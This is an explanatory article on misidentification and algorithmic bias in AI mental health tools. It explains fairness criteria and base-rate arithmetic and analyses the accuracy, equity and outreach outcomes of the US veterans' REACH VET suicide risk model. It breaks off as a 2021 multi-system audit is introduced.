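# Bias, autonomy and misidentification in AI mental health tools

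## What these tools infer and how their errors are counted

AI mental health tools estimate a person's mental state, diagnosis or risk of harm from data about them. Some run inside hospital record systems and rank patients by suicide risk. Others run on phones, in workplaces or on school email accounts, where no clinician is present and people may not know they are being assessed. The output can be a number, an alert, a suggested diagnosis or a few paragraphs of advice. Health services want these tools because clinicians miss much mental illness, especially in patients who also have physical complaints, and because software can review far more records than a clinic's staff can.

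The tools also misidentify people, which means they assign the wrong mental state, diagnosis or risk level, whether by a false alarm or a miss. Algorithmic bias means that a tool's errors or recommendations differ systematically between groups in ways their clinical condition does not justify. A tool can have either fault without the other, since it may perform equally badly for everyone, or well on average but poorly for one group.

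### The kinds of tool

To build a risk score, developers take the health records of past patients, including diagnoses, prescriptions and admissions, and fit a model that separates those who later had some outcome, such as a suicide attempt, from those who did not. The model then uses a current patient's record to calculate a score, and staff act on high scores. Researchers have built many such models. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 53 studies with a total of 35 million records, and 44 of the studies were published since 2020.

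Digital phenotyping continuously infers a person's mental state from phone and wearable data, such as how far they travel, when their screen turns off at night and how steadily they sleep. These are digital markers, which are signals from a device, voice, face or text that a tool uses to infer a mental state. Phones produce data all day, even on people who have never seen a psychiatrist, whereas a health record is updated when the patient visits a clinic. Most digital markers so far come from studies of small groups.

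Voice classifiers use features like pitch and the length of pauses to sort recordings into categories such as "depressed" and "not depressed". Text classifiers sort writing into such categories based on its words. Software that scans pupils' messages for signs of self-harm is a text classifier applied to a whole school, where nearly all pupils are in no danger.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in reply to text. People can use them for psychiatric questions even if their makers did not intend it. A clinician can paste in a case history and ask for the likely diagnosis, and a distressed person can start a conversation. Because a model usually answers in prose rather than with a fixed score, researchers have to measure its errors by experiment. They submit the same case repeatedly with one detail changed and compare the replies.

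Emotion recognition software infers feelings such as anger or boredom from a person's face, voice or bodily signals. It is also used outside medicine, for instance in workplaces, where it analyses employees who have not sought help.

### Where the labels come from

Most of these tools depend on labels, the recorded outcomes that developers train a model to predict, such as a diagnosis, a questionnaire score or a logged incident. A cancer model's label can come from a biopsy, but psychiatry has few such tests, and clinicians diagnose from symptoms using criteria in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes a proposed process for adding biological measures and data from wearables to later versions of the manual. However, KFF Health News reported the same year that,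 according to the proposal itself, psychiatric biomarkers are not ready for widespread use.

Before the manual's fifth edition came out, trials at eleven academic centres in the United States and Canada tested how well two clinicians agree about the same patient. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* reports that each patient saw two clinicians on separate occasions, and neither knew of any earlier diagnosis. Agreement was measured by kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.46 for schizophrenia and only 0.28 for major depressive disorder, with one site as low as 0.13. A journal editorial, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, called the depression result "obviously a problem". The trials took patients as they came, many with several disorders at once, which lowers agreement.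 But the records that developers train on also come from ordinary clinics, and the diagnosis in them is often, as *Bias in medical AI* notes, one provider's subjective decision.

Patients and clinicians also disagree. In *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?*, Tonge and Adams (2026) examined the records of 644,387 adults at American community health centres who had completed the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. About 43% scored 10 or more, the threshold for further assessment, but only 19% had a depression diagnosis on record. A score of 26 or 27 means answering "nearly every day" for at least eight of the nine symptoms and reporting thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half the days. Among patients with those scores, 44.5% had a depression diagnosis on record.

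Tonge and Adams then trained two decision trees, a simple type of model, on the same records, changing only the label. With the clinician's diagnosis as the label, the five most influential predictors were an anxiety diagnosis, White race, being unmarried, smoking and female gender. With the patient's own extreme questionnaire score as the label, race, smoking and gender fell out of the top five, and younger age and blood pressure came in. The questionnaire is also imperfect, since it covers only two weeks and physical illness can raise the score through tiredness and poor sleep. Neither model predicted well, so the exact ranking deserves little weight. Still, the results strongly suggest that a model trained on diagnoses learns, in part, which patients clinicians diagnose.

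A missing label is also ambiguous. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that if developers code an untested patient as healthy, the label may only reflect the lack of a test. An incident on a ward enters the data only if staff record it. People who label text also bring their own biases. *Scoping review on natural language processing applications in counselling and psychotherapy* cites a project in which coders knew where the therapists they were rating worked, and may have given higher ratings to those from well-known centres. Some labels are proxies for what developers want to measure. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, describe an American algorithm that predicted health costs as a proxy for health needs. Partly because Black patients had poorer access to care, they appeared healthier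 than equally ill White patients, and the algorithm selected fewer of them for extra help.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a clinic uses a tool to screen 10,000 people for depression, and 5% of them have it. That 5% is the base rate, the share of a population that has the condition or outcome. The tool scores everyone and flags those above a threshold. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, is also 80%. The tool then flags 400 of the 500 depressed people and misses 100, a false negative rate of 20%. It also flags 1,900 of the 9,500 people who are not depressed, a false positive rate of 20%. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition, is 400 out of 2,300, or 17%.

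Now take the same tool, with the same threshold, to a clinic where 20% of people are depressed.

| Of 10,000 people screened | Base rate 5% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 500 | 2,000 |
| True alarms | 400 | 1,600 |
| Misses | 100 | 400 |
| Do not have the condition | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| False alarms | 1,900 | 1,600 |
| Positive predictive value | 17% | 50% |

The tool makes errors at the same rates in both clinics, but a flagged person is much more likely to have the condition in the second. Dividing sensitivity by the false positive rate gives the positive likelihood ratio, which is 4 here. A flag multiplies the odds of having the condition by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 19 in the first clinic become 4 to 19 (17%), and odds of 1 to 4 in the second become 4 to 4 (50%). Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because it is 80% in both clinics, and a tool that never flagged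 anyone would reach 95% in the first.

The models that Tonge and Adams trained show the same effect in real records. Their model for clinician labels had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 86% and a positive predictive value of 37%. Their model for extreme questionnaire scores had a similar sensitivity (28%) and specificity (87%), but its positive predictive value was 3% because only 1.3% of patients scored that high.

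Suicide is rarer still, and this arithmetic limits any score that predicts it, including the US veterans' risk score. Spittal and colleagues pooled the studies that followed groups of patients over time and found a likelihood ratio for suicide of about 10, far better than the 4 in the worked example. With a base rate of 0.7%, the positive predictive value was 6%. In the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, a ratio of 10 would make one flag in a thousand correct. The same ratio would make about two flags in three correct for repeated self-harm in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm, where the base rate is 16%.

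Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random case above a random non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC doesn't account for the base rate or the threshold in use, a model with a respectable AUC can still produce poor results for patients. In the follow-up studies of self-harm that Spittal and colleagues pooled, the AUC was 0.80 and the sensitivity 46%, so the models rated more than half of those who went on to harm themselves as low risk. Studies that compared known cases with chosen controls reported an AUC of 0.93, but that design is known to exaggerate a model's accuracy, and when half the sample are cases, the predictive value is far higher than it would be in a clinic.

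Spittal and colleagues concluded that these scores are too inaccurate either for screening or for deciding who gets intensive treatment. They discuss a counterargument from one simulation, in which a programme of follow-up contact was cost-effective even when the test that selected people for it had a sensitivity of 17%, provided its specificity was 95%. They object that most of the people who needed the programme would score below the threshold and go without. The harm done by a false alarm depends on what a flag leads to, since a needless psychiatric admission is much more harmful than a needless phone call.

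### When base rates differ between groups

The two columns of the table can represent two groups of patients in one city, group A with a base rate of 5% and group B with 20%. The tool meets equalised odds, the fairness criterion that sensitivity and false positive rate be the same in every group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced this criterion and a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only equal sensitivity. The tool does not meet predictive parity, which requires the same positive predictive value in every group, because a flag is right half the time in group B but about one time in six in group A.

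Under equalised odds, depressed people have the same chance of being detected whatever their group, and people without depression have the same chance of not being flagged. Under predictive parity, a flagged person is equally likely to be depressed whatever their group, so a clinician has no reason to take a flag less seriously for one group than for another.

It would be natural to try to adjust the tool until it met both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why this cannot work. Let p be the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. As shares of the whole group, true alarms come to p(1 − FNR) and false alarms to (1 − p)FPR. The PPV fixes the ratio between those two quantities, and rearranging gives:

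FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV is the same in two groups but p differs, FPR and FNR cannot both be the same unless prediction is perfect. In the example, raising group A's PPV to 50% while keeping sensitivity at 80% would mean cutting its false positive rate to 4.2%, against 20% in group B. A well person in group B would then be nearly five times as likely to get a false alarm as a well person in group A. The tool may not be accurate enough to reach 4.2% at that sensitivity. Raising the threshold for group A removes true alarms along with false ones, and if sensitivity there fell to 40%, a PPV of 50% would mean 200 true alarms, 200 false ones and 300 depressed people missed instead of 100.

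Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to predict reoffending. Reporters at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have a high-risk rating as white defendants who did not. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims held up, which was possible because the groups in the data reoffended at different rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

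Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result that applies to risk scores as well as flags. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration within each group, which means that among people in a group assigned a 30% risk, about 30% have the condition being predicted. A calibrated score therefore means the same thing in each group, as a flag does under predictive parity, but it can still fail predictive parity at a given threshold if the groups' scores are spread differently. The second is that people who have the condition receive the same average score in every group, and the third is that people who do not have it also receive the same average score in every group. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and they can come close to holding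 only if one of those two situations is close to true. The proof assumes nothing about where the scores come from, so it applies to a panel of psychiatrists as well as to software.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires a tool to flag the same share of every group. This gives each group an equal share of whatever follows from a flag, good or bad. The tool in the example fails this criterion because it flags 23% of group A and 32% of group B. Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity that are serious for a clinical tool. It would forbid even a perfect predictor when base rates differ between groups, and it would permit a tool that picks carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as it flags the same share of each.

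Demographic parity has one advantage in that it does not use the label, which the other criteria treat as the truth. Suppose group A contains 1,000 depressed people and clinicians have recorded only 500. A sensitivity of 80% measured against those records does not show how many of the other 500 the tool detected, and some of its apparent false alarms will be people who are ill. The low base rate that made the criteria conflict would itself be a clinical error. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating medical AI, describes how a model can look inaccurate for a group because clinicians underdiagnose that group, or look accurate because it repeats their underdiagnosis.

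An autism study shows the criteria conflicting in practice. Kaat, Campagna and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions*, built a decision aid for toddlers already in an early intervention programme in Illinois. It combines checklists from caregivers and therapists with an interview and a video observation, and the label was an expert team's diagnosis. They fitted the model on 426 children and checked it on 213 others, where sensitivity was 90% and specificity 84%. They reported that equalised odds failed in every comparison, including those by sex, race and cognitive delay; the gap between boys and girls was 25 percentage points. Predictive parity held in every comparison except the one by cognitive delay.

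Only 41 of the 213 children did not have autism, so a single false alarm can change a subgroup's specificity considerably. Predictive parity was also an easy test to pass, since about 80% of the children were autistic and flagging every child would have produced a positive predictive value of about 80%. Kaat and colleagues found more false alarms among boys, White children and others in advantaged groups, and took this as a sign that the algorithm may underdiagnose minoritised children. That does not quite follow, because underdiagnosis shows up as misses, which were more common among children with cognitive delays and those in the smaller racial groups, but also among boys. They also swap the definitions of the two criteria, describing equalised odds as conditioning on the test result and predictive parity on the child's true state, although they calculate equalised odds correctly from sensitivity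 and specificity.

None of these criteria measures what happens to patients afterwards. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) examined a calculator for urinary infections in small children, whose developers had removed race as a predictor. The change brought sensitivity for Black and other children closer together. It also changed the advice on whether to take a urine sample by catheter for many children. Among Black children, the advice went from no to yes for 27 and from yes to no for 7. Anderson and colleagues then valued the likely outcomes using medical costs and found no significant change in the gap between the groups. The estimated gap did shrink by about half, so this is weak evidence that the gap stayed the same. The case is far from psychiatry, but it shows that equal sensitivity does not guarantee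 equal benefit.

### What is owed to the person scored

Error rates describe groups. A particular person with a score has other interests at stake, even when the score is right.

Autonomy is the person's control over whether and how a tool assesses them. It requires informed consent, which means knowing that a tool is in use, what data it draws on, what it tries to infer and what may happen as a result. The person must also be able to refuse without losing care, a job or a school place, and have a say in the decisions that follow. Under British guidance on self-harm, clinicians should work out with patients why they harmed themselves and what they need, but Spittal and colleagues note that service users complain of impersonal tick boxes in place of that conversation. Tonge and Adams argue that if a model's labels come only from clinicians, the patient's own account has no part in defining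 the illness that the model detects.

Confidentiality means that information about a person's mental health stays with those who need it for the purpose the person agreed to. Inference has made this harder. Someone who tells a doctor about suicidal thoughts has chosen to disclose them, but a tool can infer depression from the phone data of someone who has told nobody and may not suspect it. The inference may also be wrong, and a wrong inference does as much harm as a correct one if an employer sees it. Confidentiality usually fails through secondary use, which is the use of data for a purpose other than the one for which the person gave it.

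Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain a score, correct it if it is wrong and answer for any harm it causes. With these tools, the responsibility is divided among several parties. One company builds the model, a hospital or school picks the threshold, and a nurse or teacher decides what to do about the flag, while the people who produced the labels may have left years ago. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that a dataset's documentation state who chose the labels and how they came about, and identify any based on individual discretion or a stand-in measure. Chakradeo and colleagues, who worked with three clinicians and three patients, offer questions for staff to ask before relying on an algorithm, including who helped develop it and whether patients had wanted it. Legal duties vary with the kind of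 tool and who runs it, but people can contest a score only if they know it exists.

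## The US veterans' suicide risk score

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has ranked its patients by suicide risk every month since 2017. It uses the ranking to decide whom clinicians should contact, in a programme called REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment). *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) gives yearly suicide rates of 18 per 100,000 for non-veteran American adults, 30 for veterans and 39 for veterans who use VA health care.

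Before the score existed, VA clinicians relied mostly on their own judgement and on asking patients about suicidal thoughts, but asking misses many people. McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a set of slides from the VA's suicide prevention office, reports that 72% of suicides were among patients who had screened negative on the PHQ-9's question about death and self-harm.

### From health record to phone call

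VA researchers built the first version of the score from records for 2009 to 2011. For each month, they took every patient who died by suicide and 1% of the patients who survived. They then fitted a logistic regression with 381 variables, which multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Ronald Kessler, a health policy professor at Harvard, later helped the VA cut the list to 61 with a penalised regression, which drops variables that add little. Kessler explains in Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) that accuracy rises as variables are added, then flattens and eventually falls. The remaining variables include recent suicide attempts, emergency visits, certain prescriptions, and diagnoses such as depression and bipolar disorder. The VA set the weights in 2017 and kept them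 until 2025.

The model's training label, death by suicide, is more reliable than most in psychiatry because it comes from national death records. According to McCarthy's slides, VA facilities report only about one in three suicides among their patients, so training the model on those reports would have left out most of the deaths.

Each month the software estimates every current patient's chance of dying by suicide in the next 30 days. The VA then flags the top 0.1% at each of its 141 parent facilities, according to *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021). Because the threshold is a rank within each facility rather than a level of risk, the number of flags stays in proportion to the facility's number of patients. However, a veteran who is flagged at one hospital might not be flagged at another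 that has higher-risk patients.

A coordinator at the facility sees a flagged veteran's name on a dashboard and alerts a clinician who treats the veteran. The clinician reviews the veteran's care, tries to contact them and considers what to add, such as closer monitoring, help with coping or a safety plan for getting through a crisis. Both the coordinator and the clinician record what they did. Clinicians tried to reach 43% of flagged veterans in March 2017. By September 2021 they tried to reach 99%, and 89% of those attempts succeeded.

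### What a month of flags catches

Harris and colleagues recalculated the scores of all VA patients at the start of each of five months in 2018 and checked who died by suicide in the following 30 days. In an average month, there were 6,277,109 patients, of whom 6,276 were flagged because their scores were in the top 0.1%. An average of 179 patients died by suicide within the 30 days, including 3.4 who had been flagged.

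The positive predictive value is 3.4 out of 6,276, or 0.05%, so about one in 1,850 flagged veterans died by suicide within the month. The other 175.6 of the 179 deaths were among veterans who were not flagged, a false negative rate of 98.1%.

The size of the VA's list partly explains these results. Even if the model had put all 179 people who died on the list of 6,276, its predictive value would have been only 2.9%, the highest any model could reach with that list size and number of deaths. This explains why the predictive value could not be high, but not why the model missed people who died, since the list had ample room for all 179.

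The ranking is still far better than chance. A random list of the same length would include an average of 0.18 patients who die by suicide that month, while the real list includes 3.4. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the likelihood ratio is about 19, roughly twice what Spittal and colleagues found when they pooled models for suicide. But a VA patient's base odds of dying by suicide in a given month are about 1 to 35,000, and multiplying them by 19 raises them only to about 1 to 1,850.

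The figure is less extreme over a longer period. McCarthy and colleagues followed 30,288 flagged veterans for six months, and 84 of them, about one in 360, died by suicide.

Harris and colleagues also counted suicide attempts, using the same scores and the same flagged group.

| Average month in 2018 | Suicide | Suicide or attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome within 30 days | 179 | 2,236 |
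| Number of these in the flagged group | 3.4 | 325 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.05% | 5.2% |
| Highest possible value with 6,276 flags | 2.9% | 35.6% |
| False negative rate | 98.1% | 85.5% |
| Rate in the flagged group compared with all others | 19 times | 170 times |

About one flagged veteran in 19 attempted or died by suicide within a month. The higher base rate accounts for some of the improvement, but the model also separates the two groups much better, even though its developers trained it on deaths alone. Flagged patients had about 95 non-fatal attempts for every death, compared with about 10 among everyone else. The model seems to be much better at identifying people who will attempt suicide and survive than at identifying people who will die.

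Some of that gap may arise because the VA learns of a death wherever it happens, but learns of an attempt only if someone records it. Patients who visit often have more chances for an attempt to be recorded, and the model uses frequent visits and past attempts to predict risk. Nobody has measured how much this inflates the combined result.

Harris and colleagues caution that they could not get the scores the VA calculated in 2018 and had to reconstruct them. They also ranked patients nationally, whereas the VA ranks them by facility. A national list includes the highest scores regardless of facility, so the VA's actual lists may have included slightly fewer of the patients who died.

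The outreach programme was already running in 2018, so it may have prevented deaths that would have counted as correct flags. But even if it halved suicides in the flagged group, only 6.8 of about 182 deaths would have been among flagged veterans without it, and the model would still have missed 96%. An earlier test of the 61-variable model gave a sensitivity of 2.2%, close to the 1.9% here. Harris and colleagues also stress that they tested the model and not the programme, which could help veterans even with a poor list.

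### Whether the outreach helps

It is hard to tell whether the calls help, because veterans tend to enter the top 0.1% at a bad time, often after a suicide attempt or a hospital stay, and many would improve over the next few months without a call. McCarthy and colleagues used a design called triple differences to account for this. They measured how each outcome changed between the six months before a veteran was flagged and the six months after. They then subtracted the change among veterans just below the threshold, in the top 0.3% but outside the top 0.1%. Finally, they ran the algorithm on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, made the same comparison and subtracted that result as well.

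During the programme, the share of veterans with a documented suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points among those flagged and by 4 points among those just below the threshold, a difference of 6 points. In the earlier period, the falls were 7 and 3 points, a difference of 4. The programme was therefore associated with a reduction of 2 points.

Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate from 2 points to 5, and later papers usually quote the larger figure. The increase is odd because the groups had similar ages and proportions of men. The 2-point estimate seems safer to rely on, though both are in the same direction. Closer attention from staff may also have led them to detect more attempts, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was. Flagged veterans also completed slightly more appointments, had fewer psychiatric admissions and were more likely to get a new safety plan.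 Even with this design, the groups' trends before flagging differed a little on most outcomes other than appointments, so small effects are somewhat doubtful.

McCarthy and colleagues found no effect on deaths. In the six months after flagging, 0.28% of veterans in the programme died by suicide, compared with 0.25% of those whom the algorithm would have flagged before the programme began. A 10% reduction in suicides would have meant about eight fewer deaths among the 30,288 flagged veterans for whom cause-of-death data were available. The evaluators calculated that they would need at least 430,000 observations to detect a reduction of that size, but they had about 150,000.

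Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, extended the follow-up to 24 months and the sample to 266,246 observations. They report hazard ratios, where a value below 1 would mean that suicides fell under the programme. The ratio was 1.18 at six months, 1.25 at twelve and 0.92 at 24, and none differed significantly from 1. The confidence interval at 24 months was 0.68 to 1.24, so the result is compatible with the programme preventing nearly a third of suicides or preventing none. They estimate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over twelve months, more than five times what they had after four years of the programme.

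The outreach probably reduces suicide attempts, but nobody knows whether it reduces deaths. Dent and colleagues suggest it may work less well for men and for people who use more lethal methods. Compared with people who survive an attempt, those who die by suicide tend to be older, are more often male and have more physical illness. That would fit the 2018 counts, in which the flagged group had many attempts for each death.

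### What a false alarm costs

If a flag counts as correct only when the veteran dies by suicide within 30 days, about 6,273 of the 6,276 flags in an average month are false alarms. That would rule out a risk score for most uses, but here a flag leads to a review of the veteran's care and an offer of more help. Matthew Miller, the VA's director of suicide prevention, told Government Executive that the conversations have no script. The clinician might say that the veteran has "been identified as being at elevated risk", offer resources and ask what the veteran thinks. David Shulkin, who was VA secretary when the programme began, recalls providers saying that veterans had asked how the caller knew this was the worst time of their life. A story from the programme's sponsor is weak evidence, but it shows why "false alarm" can be a misleading term for a call to someone who is unwell and does not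 die that month.

The call still has drawbacks. Some veterans will be upset to hear that a computer has put them among the patients most likely to kill themselves, and a note of the contact goes into their record. The VA also scores patients without asking them first. Veterans first get a choice when the clinician calls, and by then they can only accept or decline the help offered, because the score already exists. The risk to confidentiality is smaller than it would be if an employer or a phone company did the scoring, because the VA already holds the data and the results go to staff involved in the veteran's care.

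Staff time is probably the largest burden. Some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to keep contacting veterans who did not respond. Staff could also use that time to work from a better list. Kessler argues that the VA would reach three times as many of the people who die by suicide, for the same money, if it considered only patients who had recently been in hospital and applied a different model to them.

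Kessler, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, tested such a model on veterans leaving psychiatric wards. The 5% with the highest scores accounted for 22.4% to 32.2% of the suicides. This can't be compared fairly with REACH VET's 1.9%, because flagging 5% of a group lets a model catch far more of the suicides than flagging 0.1%. But suicide is much more common in the months after discharge, so each call to one of these patients is more likely to go to someone in danger.

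Veterans whom the model misses can still get care from the VA. Harris and colleagues point out that care for suicidal patients can be good even when the model's accuracy is low, because these patients reach clinicians in other ways. The risk is that a clinician takes the absence of a flag as reassurance. Harris and colleagues deliberately call everyone outside the top 0.1% "lower risk" instead of "low risk". In the first evaluation, veterans just below the threshold died by suicide at more than half the rate of those above it.

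The score also covers only VA patients. Of the 6,392 veterans who died by suicide in 2021, 62% were not using VA health care, so no version of the model could have flagged them.

### Which variables count

In May 2024 the Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom that covers women's issues, examined the model's 61 variables. Its article *Artificial Intelligence* reported that the model gave extra weight to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but had no such term for any group of women. The model also left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, both linked to suicide among women veterans. About one woman in three and one man in 50 report sexual trauma during service when VA clinicians ask about it. The Markup's edition of the story, *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help*, adds that the model did not include whether veterans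 were LGBTQ+, although VA researchers had found that transgender veterans die by suicide at twice the rate of other veterans.

Miller replied that the VA had considered military sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables, but left it out because it was not among "the most powerful" predictors. Divorce and the death of a spouse predicted suicide in men but not in women. A VA spokesperson later denied that the tool prioritises men, but conceded that "being male does have a positive value" (Government Executive, *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women*, 2024).

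Miller's account is probably accurate, but it does not answer the complaint. Women were a little over 800,000 of the roughly nine million people in the VA's care, and women veterans die by suicide at a lower rate than men. A method that keeps whichever variables most improve prediction across all patients will therefore favour those that work for men. A variable that separated high-risk from low-risk women very well could improve predictions for only about a tenth of patients and a smaller share of the deaths, so the method can drop it without any statistical error.

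Underreporting makes this worse. If many survivors of sexual trauma never tell a clinician, they appear in the records as people with no such history, and the variable looks less predictive than it is. Naomi Mathis of Disabled American Veterans, a veterans' charity, objected to the VA calling the variable insignificant when so many cases go unreported.

The extra weight for men is easier to defend. Men die by suicide more often, so a score that ignored sex would overstate women's risk and understate men's. But because men and women compete for places on the same list, a woman needs a worse history than a man to get on it. A weight set in 2017 also won't stay accurate forever. Between 2020 and 2021, the suicide rate rose by 24% among women veterans and by 6% among men.

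None of this establishes that the model misses more women than men. A woman with a history of sexual trauma may also have depression or a past suicide attempt on her record, and the model counts those. The false negative rate for women would help settle the question, but neither Harris and colleagues nor the two evaluations of the programme report it. Women made up 7.0% of the flagged group in the first evaluation and 7.5% of the group just below the threshold, but those shares are hard to interpret unless we know how many of the suicides were women's. The VA told Government Executive that it had tested the algorithm for fairness across demographic groups. It declined to give the Fuller Project data on the veterans it had flagged, and its spokesperson said it would release the data only in response to a freedom of information request.

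### Retraining for veterans in the legal system

Veterans who have been in contact with the police, courts or prisons have one of the highest suicide rates of any group of VA patients, but none of the model's 61 variables covers legal trouble. These veterans therefore offer a way to test whether leaving out a group's particular risks makes a model miss that group.

Despite the omission, the model flagged these veterans disproportionately often. In the 2018 data, Harris and colleagues found that they made up 0.8% of patients but 11.8% of the flagged group, presumably because other variables, such as past attempts, captured much of their risk. The model flagged 1.5% of them, compared with 0.1% of all patients, and missed 82.4% of their suicides, compared with 98.1% overall. It therefore fails both conditions of equalised odds, because these veterans have a higher false-alarm rate and a lower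 miss rate. Their miss rate is very uncertain, however, because it is based on an average of 3.4 deaths a month, and its confidence interval runs from 57% to 97%.

Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025), in *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, then tried to improve the model for legally involved veterans. Using data from 2021, they refitted the weights to predict suicide attempts and deaths together, once for all patients and once for legally involved veterans alone. They flagged the same number of legally involved veterans each time. They also tried adding variables that clinicians had suggested, namely family discord, severe pain, a positive result on a suicide questionnaire and a past attempt that caused injury.

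| Model, judged on legally involved veterans | Positive predictive value | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted on all patients | 11.7% | 55.1% |
| Refitted on legally involved veterans | 12.4% | 52.7% |
| The same, with the extra variables | 12.1% | 53.6% |

The differences are small and not statistically significant. A simple marker for legal involvement had made no difference either. Meerwijk and colleagues still conclude that retraining for the subgroup may help more than adding variables.

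Even that cautious conclusion seems too favorable. The researchers tested each model on the same data they had used to fit it, which makes any model look better than it would on new patients. They argue that the comparison is still fair because they fitted all the models in the same way, but this kind of testing inflates results more for a model fitted to fewer cases. The subgroup had about 176 attempts and deaths a month to support some 60 variables, compared with 2,710 in the full population. That difference in inflation could easily account for the whole apparent gain of 0.7 percentage points in predictive value.

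Changing the label seems to have mattered more. With its original weights, trained on deaths, the model had a predictive value of 6.8% for attempts and deaths in this group and missed 71.9% of them. After it was refitted on all patients for the combined outcome, its predictive value was 11.7% and it missed 55.1%. The true improvement is probably smaller, because the two studies used different years and slightly different definitions of legal involvement, and the second tested the model on the data used to train it. Meerwijk and colleagues also argue that there is an ethical reason to predict attempts, since survivors may face lasting stigma and a higher risk of later suicide.

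This result also bears on the dispute about women. Adding a variable that matters to a group can satisfy critics without helping the model find more of the group's members who are in danger. Checking whether it helps requires comparing the model's miss rate for that group before and after the change.

### Version 2.0

The VA began using a new algorithm, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025. While developing it, the agency considered variables including military sexual trauma, partner violence, pregnancy, fibroids, endometriosis and ovarian cysts. According to a December 2025 Military.com article, *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk*, the finished model includes sexual trauma and partner violence and no longer uses race or ethnicity. By then the programme had flagged more than 130,000 veterans, and Congress had encouraged the VA to keep using predictive models.

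*BMJ Mental Health* published the new model in 2026. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's short summary of the work, *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, describes a model trained on data from more than seven million veterans observed between 2016 and 2019. The model uses 650 predictors, including facts about the area where a veteran lives, and ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of several models. The laboratory reports that it identifies cases better, concentrates more of the risk in the flagged group and has "equitable performance across demographic groups", but the summary gives no figures for these claims.

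The laboratory does not specify which fairness criterion it means by "equitable", and the criteria conflict when suicide rates differ between groups. The training data also end in 2019, before the rise in women's suicides that made the criticism much stronger. Clinicians will find it harder to see why a particular veteran is on the list when the model is an ensemble with 650 predictors rather than a regression with 61 weights. Researchers are also trying to improve predictions further by using the text of clinical notes, as in *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* (March 2026).

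If the VA keeps flagging one patient in a thousand, better predictors can raise the score's predictive value only to a limited extent. Suppose version 2.0 flags three times as many of the patients who die by suicide as the old model did in 2018. About ten of the 179 people who die in a month would then be on the list, the false negative rate would be 94%, and one flag in about 600 would precede a suicide within 30 days. To reach many more of the people who die, the VA would need either a much larger improvement or a longer list, with more staff to make the calls.

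The removal of race and ethnicity is also incomplete, since the new predictors include facts about where veterans live, which often correlate with race in the United States.

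## Suicide prediction across racial groups in seven US health systems

Dropping race from a suicide model, as the VA did in 2025, could help or harm Black patients, depending on how the model scored them before. In April 2021, R. Yates Coley and colleagues at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care organisation, published an audit in *JAMA Psychiatry* that compared how well suicide prediction models worked across racial and ethnic groups. It was probably the first such test of current suicide prediction methods, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021).

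### The 2021 audit

Coley and colleagues collected data on 13,980,570 outpatient mental health visits by 1.4 million patients aged 13 or older at seven health systems between 2009 and 2017. They trained models to predict death by suicide within 90 days of a visit. There were 768 such deaths, but 3,143 visits count as cases because many of these patients had several appointments in their last three months. The researchers randomly assigned half of the patients to a training set and tested the models on the other half.

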